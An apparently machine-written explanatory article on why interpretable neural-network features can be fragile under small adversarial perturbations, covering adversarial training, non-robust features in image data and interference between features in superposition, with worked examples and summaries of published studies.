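# Interpretable but fragile features in neural networks, and what fragility means for explanations

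## What an interpretable feature is and how its fragility is measured

An interpretable feature is a part of a neural network whose activity tracks something people can name, such as snow in a photograph or a harmful request in a message. Researchers look for such features to explain how a network arrives at its outputs, and sometimes to detect unwanted behavior. Some of these features are fragile. They respond correctly to ordinary inputs, but a change that people barely notice can switch them on or off.

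A neural network consists of layers of units. In the simplest case, a unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and passes on a result called its activation. In an image network, the first layer takes in the brightness values of the pixels, and the last gives a score for each possible answer. Nobody specifies what the units in between should respond to. Training adjusts their weights until the network's answers are right, and researchers work out afterwards what each unit responds to.

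*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines individual units in VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. One unit near the end of the network responds to snow, and "snow" looks like a sound label for it. It is one of the four units whose removal most damages the network's recognition of ski resorts, and the other three respond to mountains, houses and trees. The researchers took a photograph that the network had correctly classified as a ski resort and searched for a small change that would make it answer "bedroom". The altered photograph looks the same as the original. But the snow, mountain, house and tree units responded less to it, while units for beds, sofas and people's heads became more active in places where the picture contains none of these.

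### Units, directions and labels

A unit can be one artificial neuron or one channel of a layer, meaning a single filter that the network applies at every position in the image. A feature can be a single unit or a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a particular mixture of many units. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the activations h of a layer as approximately a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where each v is the direction of one feature and each a is that feature's strength on the given input. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, in which case their directions overlap (superposition). Researchers find directions using linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read one property from the activations, or sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to reconstruct the activations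 as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

Interpretability researchers usually use "feature" to mean a unit or direction inside a particular network whose strength tracks some property of the input. The word is used more broadly in research on adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that make a network give wrong answers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a real number. Under this definition, a measure of how furry an image looks is a feature, and so is a measure of a speckle pattern nobody could describe.

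The label is the short description that a person or a program attaches to the feature. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, consider a label good if it lets a reader predict which inputs will strongly activate the unit and which will not. Perhaps the most common check is to show people the inputs that activate the unit most and ask whether the label fits them. This is weak evidence on its own, because a label that is too broad can also fit those inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a unit that responds to pets, and six test images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. All three images that activate the unit show pets, so "pet" gets a perfect score. "Animal" does too, because the check leaves out the three animals that don't activate the unit. When they randomly doubled the number of images carrying the correct label for real units, the score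 from top-activating images did not fall for any unit. Only five of the 18 scoring methods they examined reliably detected both labels that were too broad and labels that were too narrow.

Better evidence comes from predicting the unit's behaviour on new inputs. VGG-16's training data had no label for airplanes, only for scenes such as airfields and hangars, yet Bau and colleagues found a unit that appeared to detect them. They tested it on a separate collection of object photographs, where a threshold on the unit's activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy (guessing would give 50%). In scene images, however, the overlap between the region where the unit was most active and the region the airplane occupied was only 9% of their combined area. The label therefore predicts whether an airplane is present well, but its exact location poorly. A feature is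 interpretable to the extent that its label predicts its behaviour on ordinary inputs.

Neither check shows that the network uses the feature. To test that, researchers switch the feature off or on and see how the output changes. Setting the four ski-resort units to zero cut the network's accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0% at telling ski resorts from other scenes. Setting the 20 most important units to zero cut it to 53.5%, close to guessing, while accuracy over all 365 scenes barely changed. In a separate network that generates pictures of churches, Bau and colleagues switched on 20 "door" units. This added a door in plausible places, such as on a wall, but did almost nothing in the sky or on a tree.

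The snow unit does well on this kind of evidence, but it still failed on the altered photograph. These results are consistent because the tests used ordinary images, whereas someone had searched for the altered one.

### Measuring the largest possible change

A perturbation δ is a change added to an input x. Its size is commonly measured either as the largest change to any single pixel value or as the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value. The limit on size, in either measure, is ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a per-pixel limit of 4/255 allows each value to move by up to four of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Turning one pixel from black to white has a length of √3, or about 1.73, because a pixel has three colour values. The limit is an imperfect proxy for the requirement that people should see the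 same thing before and after the change.

Researchers can pick a perturbation within that limit at random or search for the one that does the most harm. The search usually follows the gradient, which measures how a slight change in each pixel affects the quantity under attack. The algorithm repeatedly takes a small step in the harmful direction and, if the result exceeds the limit, moves it back inside.

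Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, apply this search to single units. If r(x) is the response of a unit to image x, its worst-case sensitivity at that image is

s(x, ε) = max |r(x) − r(x + δ)|, over all perturbations δ of size at most ε.

They average this over many images and divide by the standard deviation of the unit's response to clean images, which describes how much the response ordinarily varies from one picture to another. A value of 1 means that an invisible change can move the response about as far as a typical change of picture does. Dividing by the standard deviation also allows artificial units to be compared with neurons in the primate visual cortex, even though activations have an arbitrary scale and neural responses are measured in spikes per second.

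Any measured value of the ratio is a lower bound, because a search can miss the worst perturbation. For artificial units, Guo and colleagues kept the best of 100 searches from random starting points, so the true value is probably not much higher. The gap may be larger for biological neurons, because their wiring can't be read directly. A feature that is inactive on nearly all images can also score high just because its standard deviation is small. A feature is fragile when its response shifts a lot even though the image changes in ways that leave the labelled property intact. High sensitivity alone doesn't show this, since a snow unit's response should change when somebody paints out the snow.

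An attack on the network's final answer measures something slightly different, because it has to work through the units on which the answer depends. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, attacked the classifications of a network called ResNet-152 and recorded which units changed most. Most of the 100 most-changed units in each layer they examined were interpretable, and in most comparisons these units matched nameable concepts better than randomly chosen ones did. This result may reflect the units' importance as much as their fragility, since Bau and colleagues found that the units important to many classes are also the most interpretable ones. Attacking each unit separately, as in the formula above, avoids this problem.

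### How invisible changes add up

A single linear unit shows why the worst case can be so much worse than the typical one. Suppose its input is a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, which gives n = 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. The unit multiplies each number by a weight of either +1/√n or −1/√n and adds the results. If the pixel values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the variance of the response is n × (1/n) × 0.25², so its standard deviation is also 0.25.

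Now change every value by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary digital image can record. In the worst direction each change has the same sign as its weight, so every contribution pushes the response the same way:

n × (1/√n) × (1/255) = √n/255 ≈ 1.52.

That is about six standard deviations. If the signs are chosen at random instead, the contributions nearly all cancel and the response typically moves by 1/255, or about 0.004. The two perturbations are the same size by either measure, since each changes every value by 1/255 and has a length of 1.52, which is less than the length of a change that turns a single pixel from black to white. They differ only in direction, but the first moves the response √n, or 388, times as far as the second typically does.

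Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed this mechanism for whole networks in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Because the limit on each pixel's change stays fixed as the number of pixels grows, many negligible changes can add up to a large one. They changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image network, with a perturbation of about one brightness step per pixel. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for linear classifiers random noise must be roughly √d times as long as the worst-case perturbation to change the answer, where d is the number of input values. They extended the result to non-linear classifiers whose boundaries between classes are not too curved. Even when the search is confined to a randomly chosen 1% of the dimensions, the perturbation needs to be only about ten times as long as the worst-case one.

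The figure of six standard deviations is not an estimate for any real unit, because real pixels are correlated. If all the weights were positive, the unit would measure average brightness, and the worst perturbation would still move its response by 1.52. But if average brightness varied between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the response would have a standard deviation of about 39, so the perturbation would move it by only about 0.04 standard deviations. For a unit whose weights pick out a fine pattern that hardly varies between natural images, the shift would be far more than six standard deviations. Fragility therefore depends on how far the worst perturbation moves the response compared with how far ordinary images move it.

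Real networks are not linear, but they are often piecewise linear. Goodfellow and colleagues' account implies that an image and its perturbed copy should lie in the same linear piece. Tests in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found them in different pieces, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. Small contributions can still add up across the bends, but linearity cannot fully explain why the attack works.

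### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training makes the worst-case search part of training. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) formulated it as two nested problems, which became the standard form. The researcher first fixes the set of allowed perturbations, such as all those that change no pixel by more than ε. For each training image, an inner search finds the allowed perturbation that causes the most error. An outer step then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error on the perturbed image, measured against the original correct label. The search then runs again, because a different perturbation may be the worst for the new weights.

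Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack, as expected from the linear example. In Goodfellow and colleagues' early experiments on handwritten digits, an ordinary network got 89.4% of attacked images wrong. Training on attacked images reduced the error rate to 17.9%, while training on random noise with the same per-pixel limit left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise.

After this procedure, a network is only partly robust, and only to the kind and size of perturbation in question. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy for four strong classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a per-pixel limit of 4/255. The best of them, Swin-L, classified 79.7% of clean images correctly and 62.3% under a battery of strong attacks within that limit. For ResNet-101,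 the figures were 71.0% and 42.2%.

Guo and colleagues found that worst-case perturbations also moved internal units near the end of a standard ResNet-50 by more than ten times their ordinary standard deviation on average, and moved units in adversarially trained versions far less. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) plots sensitivity against ε for networks fitted to predict brain responses. Sensitivity rises steeply in standard networks, starting at very small perturbations, and stays lower in robust ones. Both kinds of network had predicted the brain data about equally well, so accuracy on ordinary inputs did not reveal the difference.

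### What exactly changed?

People call several different failures "fragile", and these failures have different consequences. In the ski-resort photograph, the model's own feature changed. The snow unit produced a different number, later layers used it, and the model gave a wrong answer.

Sometimes the change is only in the tool used to interpret the model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network with its own weights. A shift in the model's activations that is too small to affect anything the model does next could still push one of the autoencoder's dictionary entries across its activation threshold, making a feature seem to appear or vanish. That would be a reason to distrust the autoencoder, but not evidence that the model represents the input differently.

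An explanation can change even when the prediction stays the same. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) perturbed images so that they looked the same and received the same predicted label, but had very different importance maps, which are meant to mark the pixels that mattered most to the prediction. Explanations that point to influential training examples were open to the same attack. An unchanged prediction does not show that the features behind it stayed the same, since later layers can cancel or discard a change in earlier ones. To tell whether a perturbation changed the features, the explanation or the prediction, one has to record the model's activations, the interpretability tool's output and the final answer before and after it.

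## Patterns in the data that predict well but break under small changes

Ordinary training rewards a network only for giving right answers on ordinary images. If a faint pattern of pixels tends to accompany dogs in photographs, using it will make the network more accurate, whether or not people can see the pattern. Ilyas and colleagues argue that standard image collections contain many such patterns, that networks rely on them, and that adversarial examples often work by reversing them. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, part of the fragility comes from the data, and repairing faults in the network will not remove that part.

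### Useful features and robustly useful ones

"Feature" has its broad sense here, so f(x) is simply a number computed from an image x. Ilyas and colleagues take a task with two possible answers, y = +1 or y = −1, and rescale f so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. The feature is useful if it correlates with the right answer:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over images and their right answers. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives an attacker who changes every image in the most damaging way allowed:

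E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0,

where the minimum is over all perturbations δ of size at most ε. For a non-robust feature, the average without an attacker is clearly positive and the average with one is negative. The attacker can turn good evidence for the right answer into evidence for the wrong one. Linear features that draw on many input values are especially exposed, since tiny changes to each value add up.

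*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the fragile feature is the better predictor. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and one value that equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. It also has d further values, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of any one of these further values matches y only about 51% of the time. But their average has mean 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is almost always right. An attacker who can shift every value by up to 0.06 can move this average from around 0.03y to around −0.03y, which makes its sign almost always wrong. The same shift can't change the sign of the first value, because that value is always +1 or −1.

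| | Single value | Average of 10,000 values |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Usefulness under attack | 0.84 | −0.95 |
| Accuracy on ordinary inputs | 95% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy under attack | 95% | 0.1% |

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on this task has at most 19% accuracy under attack, however much data it learns from. On ordinary inputs, the two features disagree about 5% of the time, and the average is nearly always right when they do, so a classifier that is 99% accurate must side with the average in at least four out of five disagreements. Under attack, the features disagree about 95% of the time and the average is nearly always wrong, so a classifier that usually sides with it is usually wrong too.

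The conflict is a property of this invented task and does not necessarily occur with real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues describe another task on which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training produces a fragile one because the training objective does not favour the robust one.

They also work out how adversarial training changes a classifier when each of two classes forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. The best ordinary classifier gives large weights to directions in which the data hardly vary, because even a small difference there is informative. A small perturbation in such a direction therefore changes the classifier's output a lot. Adversarial training does not change the estimated centres of the clouds, but it acts as if the data varied more in every direction. This matters most where the true variation is tiny, so the classifier relies less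 on those directions.

### Training on images without the fragile patterns

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain non-robust features by building a training set that left most of them out. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and began with an adversarially trained network, which should rely mainly on robust features. For each training image, they recorded the activations of the network's next-to-last layer. They then picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activations. They gave the adjusted image the first image's label. Patterns that the robust network ignores came mostly from the randomly chosen image, so they were unrelated to the label.

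A new network was then trained on these rebuilt images in the ordinary way, without attacks. A control experiment repeated the procedure with activations from an ordinary network. The table gives accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training | Clean images | Perturbation length 0.25 | Perturbation length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
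| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, shifts each value by a little over two brightness steps. Changing the data alone raised accuracy under the smaller attack from 4.5% to 48.2%. The network's design and the training algorithm stayed ordinary throughout, so they cannot be the only causes of fragility. Training on the rebuilt images still produced much less robustness than adversarial training does.

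Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, retested this result with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. With perturbations of length 0.5, they measured 18.9% accuracy, not far below the original figure. They also tested a per-pixel limit of 4/255, which is harder because it allows perturbations up to 0.87 long. Under that limit they reported 12.4% in one comparison and concluded that the supposedly robust images do not produce robust networks. The retest supports a modest reading, in which some of the fragility comes from the data and the rest from the network and its training.

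### Training on images that look mislabelled

The better-known experiment keeps the fragile patterns predictive of the labels but makes all the visible features misleading. Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong class for each training image, searched for a perturbation no longer than 0.5 that made an ordinary network predict that class, and relabelled the perturbed image to match. To a person, the resulting training set looks like unaltered photographs with incorrect labels.

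In one version, the researchers chose the wrong class at random. In the other, they always used the next class on the list, so every bird was labelled "cat" and every deer "dog". They then trained a new network from scratch on the relabelled images and tested it on clean photographs with their correct labels. They ran the same test on a version of ImageNet with its classes merged into nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds and insects.

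| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Merged ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The next-class result is the more informative of the two. A network that learned from what people can see would have learned to call birds cats, and would have done worse than guessing (10% on CIFAR-10). The actual network was right 43.7% of the time and gave the shifted answer only 16.2% of the time. When the perturbations were made with a robust network instead, the newly trained network was right 5.8% of the time and gave the shifted answer 65.5% of the time. So the useful signal came from perturbations that exploit an ordinary network's fragility.

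This shows that the perturbations contained patterns that also occur in clean photographs and predict their class there. Accuracy was about the same (44%) on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected set of test images, so the patterns were not specific to the original test set. The experiment also suggests why an attack designed for one network often works on another. The researchers trained five network designs on the next-class images, and the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original attacks.

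The experiment does not show how much an ordinary network depends on these patterns, because it made the visible evidence useless or misleading. It also does not show what the patterns are or that every successful attack uses them.

### Bugs, leaks and shortcuts

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes attacks that do not use such patterns. Nakkiran searched for perturbations that fooled one network while ten others, trained from different random starting weights, still gave the right answer. With a per-pixel limit of 8/255, these perturbations fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard attacks. Nakkiran then used them to repeat the next-class experiment, in which a new network is trained on images perturbed toward the next class and labeled as that class. The new network classified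 2.5% of clean images correctly and assigned 75.9% to the next class, so it had learned only from the visible content.

A network can also be fragile when nothing in the data makes it so. Nakkiran generated nearly black and nearly white images, with a little noise in the pixels, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple classifier can separate the two classes by a huge margin. But when a network was trained until it had memorised almost every label, including the wrong ones, perturbations about one-ninetieth as large as those the simple classifier withstands changed its answer on nearly all test images. Stopping training early produced a robust network.

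Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept both results. They reply that they meant to show only that non-robust features exist and cause some adversarial examples, not all of them, so repairing bugs won't be enough. They add that Nakkiran's attacks fit their account of transfer, because the perturbations that failed to fool new networks also gave new networks nothing to learn. That seems right, but the balance between visible and hidden patterns depends on the attack. When Nakkiran used standard attacks with the per-pixel limit, the new network gave more shifted answers (40.4%) than correct ones (23.7%). With a limit on the perturbation's length, it gave more correct answers (33.2%) than shifted ones (27.3%).

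An attack that changes a unit's activation may have altered a predictive pattern in the input, or it may have exploited an accident of that network's training. The size of the change does not distinguish the two, but checking whether the same perturbation affects separately trained networks would help. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes a rival explanation, interference between overlapping directions.

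Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, raised a narrower doubt, that a perturbation towards "cat" might also add a faint trace of something visibly cat-like. When the wrong labels are random, they have no correlation with the visible content of the images, so a classifier could learn from even a faint trace. Goh tested this using ten linear features that are provably robust to perturbations of length 0.25. A classifier that saw only those features and trained on the random-label images reached 23.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images, so leakage explains at least part of the 63.3%. On the next-class images the same test gave 6.8%, which is below chance. Ilyas and colleagues got a similar figure to Goh's 23.5% when they made the random-label set with a robust network, with an accuracy of 25.2%. The random-label result therefore overstates how well fragile features predict on their own, but leakage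 does not explain the next-class result.

The definition also has a problem. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) showed that adding a useless but very sensitive signal to a robust feature produces something that counts as useful and non-robust. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous, because every data set has non-robust features by that definition. Ilyas and his co-authors reply by appealing to the experiment instead of the definition. If the attack had reversed only a useless component, the network trained on next-class labels would have learned the visible association and failed on clean images. This is a good answer, but it means the evidence for non-robust features is stronger than the theory of what they are.

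Li and colleagues tested whether robust and non-robust features remain useful when networks learn in other ways. They rebuilt training images to keep only the robust or only the non-robust features of networks trained to classify, then trained new networks on these images. They used ordinary classification and three methods that need no labels: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in missing patches, and removing noise. They then used a linear probe to predict the class from each network's activations, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached when the network was trained on the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Attacks transferred well between different network designs trained to classify, but poorly between training methods, even with the same design.

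They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, not "real" features. The measurements are evidence against the idea that any learner will find and use these patterns. But the conclusion depends on defining a real feature as one that is useful under every method. For instance, training a network to match altered copies of an image rewards it for ignoring whatever the alterations change, which may include faint pixel patterns. A pattern could therefore score poorly because the method discards it, even though it predicts the class.

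### Do robust networks have more recognisable features?

If ordinary networks rely on both visible and invisible evidence, adversarially trained networks should rely more on the visible kind. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked for this in the next-to-last layer of ResNet-50 networks. They started from a photograph or random noise and changed the pixels to make one unit respond as strongly as possible. In ordinary networks, the result usually looked meaningless or much like the starting image. In adversarially trained networks, it contained recognisable objects or parts. The same unit produced the same kind of content from different starting points, and this content also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most.

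They also took two unrelated photographs and altered one until it produced the same activations as the other. The altered photograph could still look like the original when the network was an ordinary one, but with a robust network it came to resemble the other photograph, even for kinds of objects absent from the training data.

This result follows partly from robustness itself, because searching for an image that excites a unit is almost the same procedure as attacking it. In an ordinary network the search can succeed through invisible changes, but in a robust one it has to make larger changes, which people can see. The result shows that robust units are easier to visualise, but not that their labels predict responses to ordinary photographs any better, or that robust networks sort images as people do. Testing that last claim requires a comparison with human judgement.

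The line between visible and invisible evidence is not sharp either. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) finds that fragile features respond to patterns entangled with those that robust features use. For example, the texture of a dog's nose may be part of the dog's overall shape. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) averaged perturbations of the same photograph from 270 networks. Perturbations from a single network look like noise, but the averages showed outlines of the pictured object, and people picked its class from a list of 20 with 80.7% accuracy. Any error counted as success for these attacks, and they mostly worked by weakening the object already in the picture. The experiment therefore shows that networks share some recognisable evidence, but not that the hidden patterns in the next-class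 experiment are recognisable.

Recent work on language models partially supports the link between robustness and simpler internals. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) continued training copies of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Elimadi trained one copy normally and the others to withstand perturbations of the numerical vectors that represent the tokens. In the main test, the models had to complete a sentence about two people with the name of the one who receives something. The normal copy and the most robust one both answered correctly more than 99% of the time.

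In sparse autoencoders trained on the two copies, 1,612 features were active at the relevant words for the normal model and 1,196 for the robust one, or 26% fewer. Elimadi also looked for circuits, meaning sets of internal connections that are enough to reproduce the behaviour. The robust model's circuit was not always smaller than the normal model's.

| Share of the behaviour reproduced | Connections needed, normal model | Connections needed, robust model |
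|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The advantage at 90% and 95% held for all four robust models that passed the study's checks, and for a pair trained on different text. A near-complete account of this behaviour would therefore involve far fewer parts in a robust model. But Elimadi counted features and connections without testing whether people could label them. The result also covers only one behaviour in a small model, and the robust model performed worse on a second task, comparing years (a score of 0.44 against 0.67). Robustness does not always mean fewer features, either. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found that adversarial training can expand the set of features a network represents. Most of the evidence that robust networks have more recognisable features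 still comes from image networks.

### Information without a description

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, discusses whether non-robust features are real aspects of the world. It suggests that people may miss them because their eyesight is not sharp enough, or because the mind cannot grasp fine patterns spread across a whole image. The next-class experiment gives a reason to call at least some of them real, since they predicted what was in photographs the network had never seen. A pattern can carry information about dogs because of how often it occurs with them, even if people cannot describe it briefly because they cannot see it or have no words for it.

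A unit's label can therefore be accurate but incomplete. Suppose a unit responds to both visible snow and a faint texture that nearly always accompanies it in photographs. The label "snow" would predict the unit's response to ordinary photographs very well, but an attacker could change that response by reversing the texture and leaving the snow in place. Nobody has shown that the snow unit in VGG-16 works this way, but tests on ordinary photographs could not rule it out.

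Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of a model can be both meaningful to people and faithful as long as the model relies on non-robust features. They also warn that making visualisations look more natural may hide predictive features that the model uses. Their conclusion is convincing for labels that name visible things, but less so for explanations in general, because a pattern that nobody can see may still have an exact technical description. In the example from Tsipras and colleagues, the fragile feature is the average of 10,000 values. That description is enough to predict the feature's response to any input, attacked or not, though nobody would find it by looking at the inputs that activate the feature most.

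## How features that share dimensions disturb one another

Fragility can also come from the way a network stores its features. Even if every pattern the network relies on is plainly visible, so that no small change to a photograph could reverse any of them, the network may have more patterns to represent than its layers have dimensions. The patterns' directions then overlap, so small disturbances in many features can add up to a large disturbance in one.

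### More features than dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into a layer with two dimensions and then recover them. The networks stored more features when each feature was rarer. When the features were active on most inputs, the networks gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, they stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent from 90%, they stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

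A layer with m dimensions can hold at most m directions at right angles to one another. But the number of directions that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with m, so a wide layer can hold far more than m features if the network still works with some overlap between them.

The cost appears when a later layer reads a feature. As before, write the activations as h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, and let each direction v have length 1. Reading feature j means projecting h onto vⱼ, which multiplies every term by vⱼ. The feature's own term becomes aⱼ, because vⱼ·vⱼ = 1, and the others remain as a sum:

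vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), over all features i other than j.

The product vⱼ·vᵢ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is zero when they are at right angles. The sum is the interference, the part of the readout that comes from features other than j.

On ordinary inputs the interference stays small. Most features are absent from any one input, so most of the interference terms are zero. The overlaps have mixed signs, so the remaining terms partly cancel. The network can also reduce the remaining interference by subtracting a constant from the readout and setting negative results to zero. None of this helps much against an input chosen to activate many features slightly, each with the sign that pushes the readout the same way. The mathematics of compressed sensing explains why a network can recover sparse features at all, but *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are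 Superposition* points out that the guarantees of compressed sensing hold with high probability under random conditions, not against an adversary.

### A worked example

Suppose a target feature overlaps with 400 others, half with a cosine of 0.1 and half with −0.1. These 401 directions need at least about 80 dimensions to keep all their pairwise cosines between −0.1 and 0.1, so we assume the layer has about 80, or one for every five features.

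Suppose each feature is active on one input in 200, independently of the rest, and has a strength of 1 when active. On average, two of the 400 other features are active at once. The interference is typically about 0.14 in size and exceeds 0.5 on roughly one input in 4,000. If a detector reports the target whenever the readout exceeds 0.5, about 95% of its reports are correct, so the target's label would do well in any test on ordinary data.

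Now let an attacker move the strength of every feature by at most 0.1, up or down according to the sign of its overlap. The target's readout shifts by

0.1 + 400 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 4.1.

Without overlap, the readout would shift by 0.1. Instead, it is about four times what it would be if the target were present, even though no feature has changed by more than a tenth of its normal strength.

The comparison looks different if the limit applies to the length of the whole change. Moving 401 features by 0.1 each gives a length of about 2, so take 2 as the budget. The attacker does best by moving each feature in proportion to its effect on the readout, which produces a shift of

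2 × √(1² + 400 × 0.1²) = 2√5 ≈ 4.5.

Without overlap, the attacker would use the whole budget on the target and shift the readout by 2. Overlap therefore multiplies the worst-case shift by 41 under one limit and by 2.2 under the other.

The second comparison understates the problem, though. Raising the target's own strength by 2 amounts to putting the labelled property into the input, so the readout should shift, and this shift is not a sign of fragility. If the attacker cannot change the target's strength, the readout shifts by 4.0 under either limit when the features overlap and not at all when they don't.

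Real attacks are more constrained than this example. In many networks a feature's strength can't fall below zero, so an attacker who starts with inactive features can use only the 200 with positive overlaps, which reduces the shift from 4.1 to 2.1. The attacker also has to work by changing pixels or words, which may not allow control over hundreds of features at once.

### Causes and effects in toy networks

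Elhage and colleagues tested whether such attacks work on their small networks. Without superposition, the network's output for one feature depends on the inputs with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights become roughly (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small number produced by the overlaps, so an attacker can alter the output by changing the inputs for other features. They allowed perturbations one tenth as long as the average input. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and the rise closely followed the number of features per dimension. More training data would not remove the weakness, since overlapping directions can be the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data.

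Gorton and Lewis extended this work by training 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. The networks differed only in how often the features were active, from always to 10% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, which was associated with greater vulnerability.

The networks with rarer features also saw different inputs, which is a weakness of this experiment. Gorton and Lewis expect that difference to work against their result, because an attacker has fewer open paths through the network when fewer features are active. They also ran the experiment in the other direction, training new networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs with the same range of feature frequencies. These networks were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair that Gorton and Lewis examined closely, average interference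 in the robust network was about half that in the ordinary one.

So in toy networks, superposition affects robustness and is itself changed by training for robustness. The relationship is not exact, since robust networks often resisted attacks better than their number of features per dimension would predict, and vulnerability dipped temporarily when features formed pairs of opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as their amount. The worked example suggests that vulnerability may have dipped because an attacker has only one other feature to push when a feature overlaps with only one other.

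Eliminating superposition entirely may be impractical. Elhage and colleagues briefly tried adversarial training and had to use perturbations 80% as long as the input to eliminate it. If networks need superposition to hold everything they have learned, they will lose some of what they have learned when they are made robust.

### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

If interference causes the fragility, we should be able to predict from the overlaps which perturbation will work. Stevinson and colleagues tested this with an artificial task in which each input holds separate pieces of evidence for k classes, and the right answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network had to pass this evidence through a layer with only m dimensions, fewer than k. Because the researchers knew the rule, they could recompute the right answer after every perturbation. They counted an attack as successful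 only if the network's answer changed while the right answer did not.

For a linear network, they proved that the most damaging perturbation of a given length is proportional to

Wᵀ(wₜ − wₛ),

where W is the matrix that maps the input into the narrow layer, and wₛ and wₜ are the directions from which the network reads the original class and the class the attacker wants. Evidence for some third class changes to the extent that its direction overlaps with wₜ − wₛ. The perturbation can therefore look arbitrary, raising the evidence for one unrelated class and lowering it for another, although the overlaps dictate each change.

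The perturbations found by an ordinary gradient search closely matched this prediction. The cosine between the two was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, while random directions scored about zero. This agreement is partly expected, because the gradient in a linear network already points roughly along the predicted direction. Varying the overlap gave better evidence. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 75.8% for four classes to 11.1% for eight. When the researchers kept one class's direction at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

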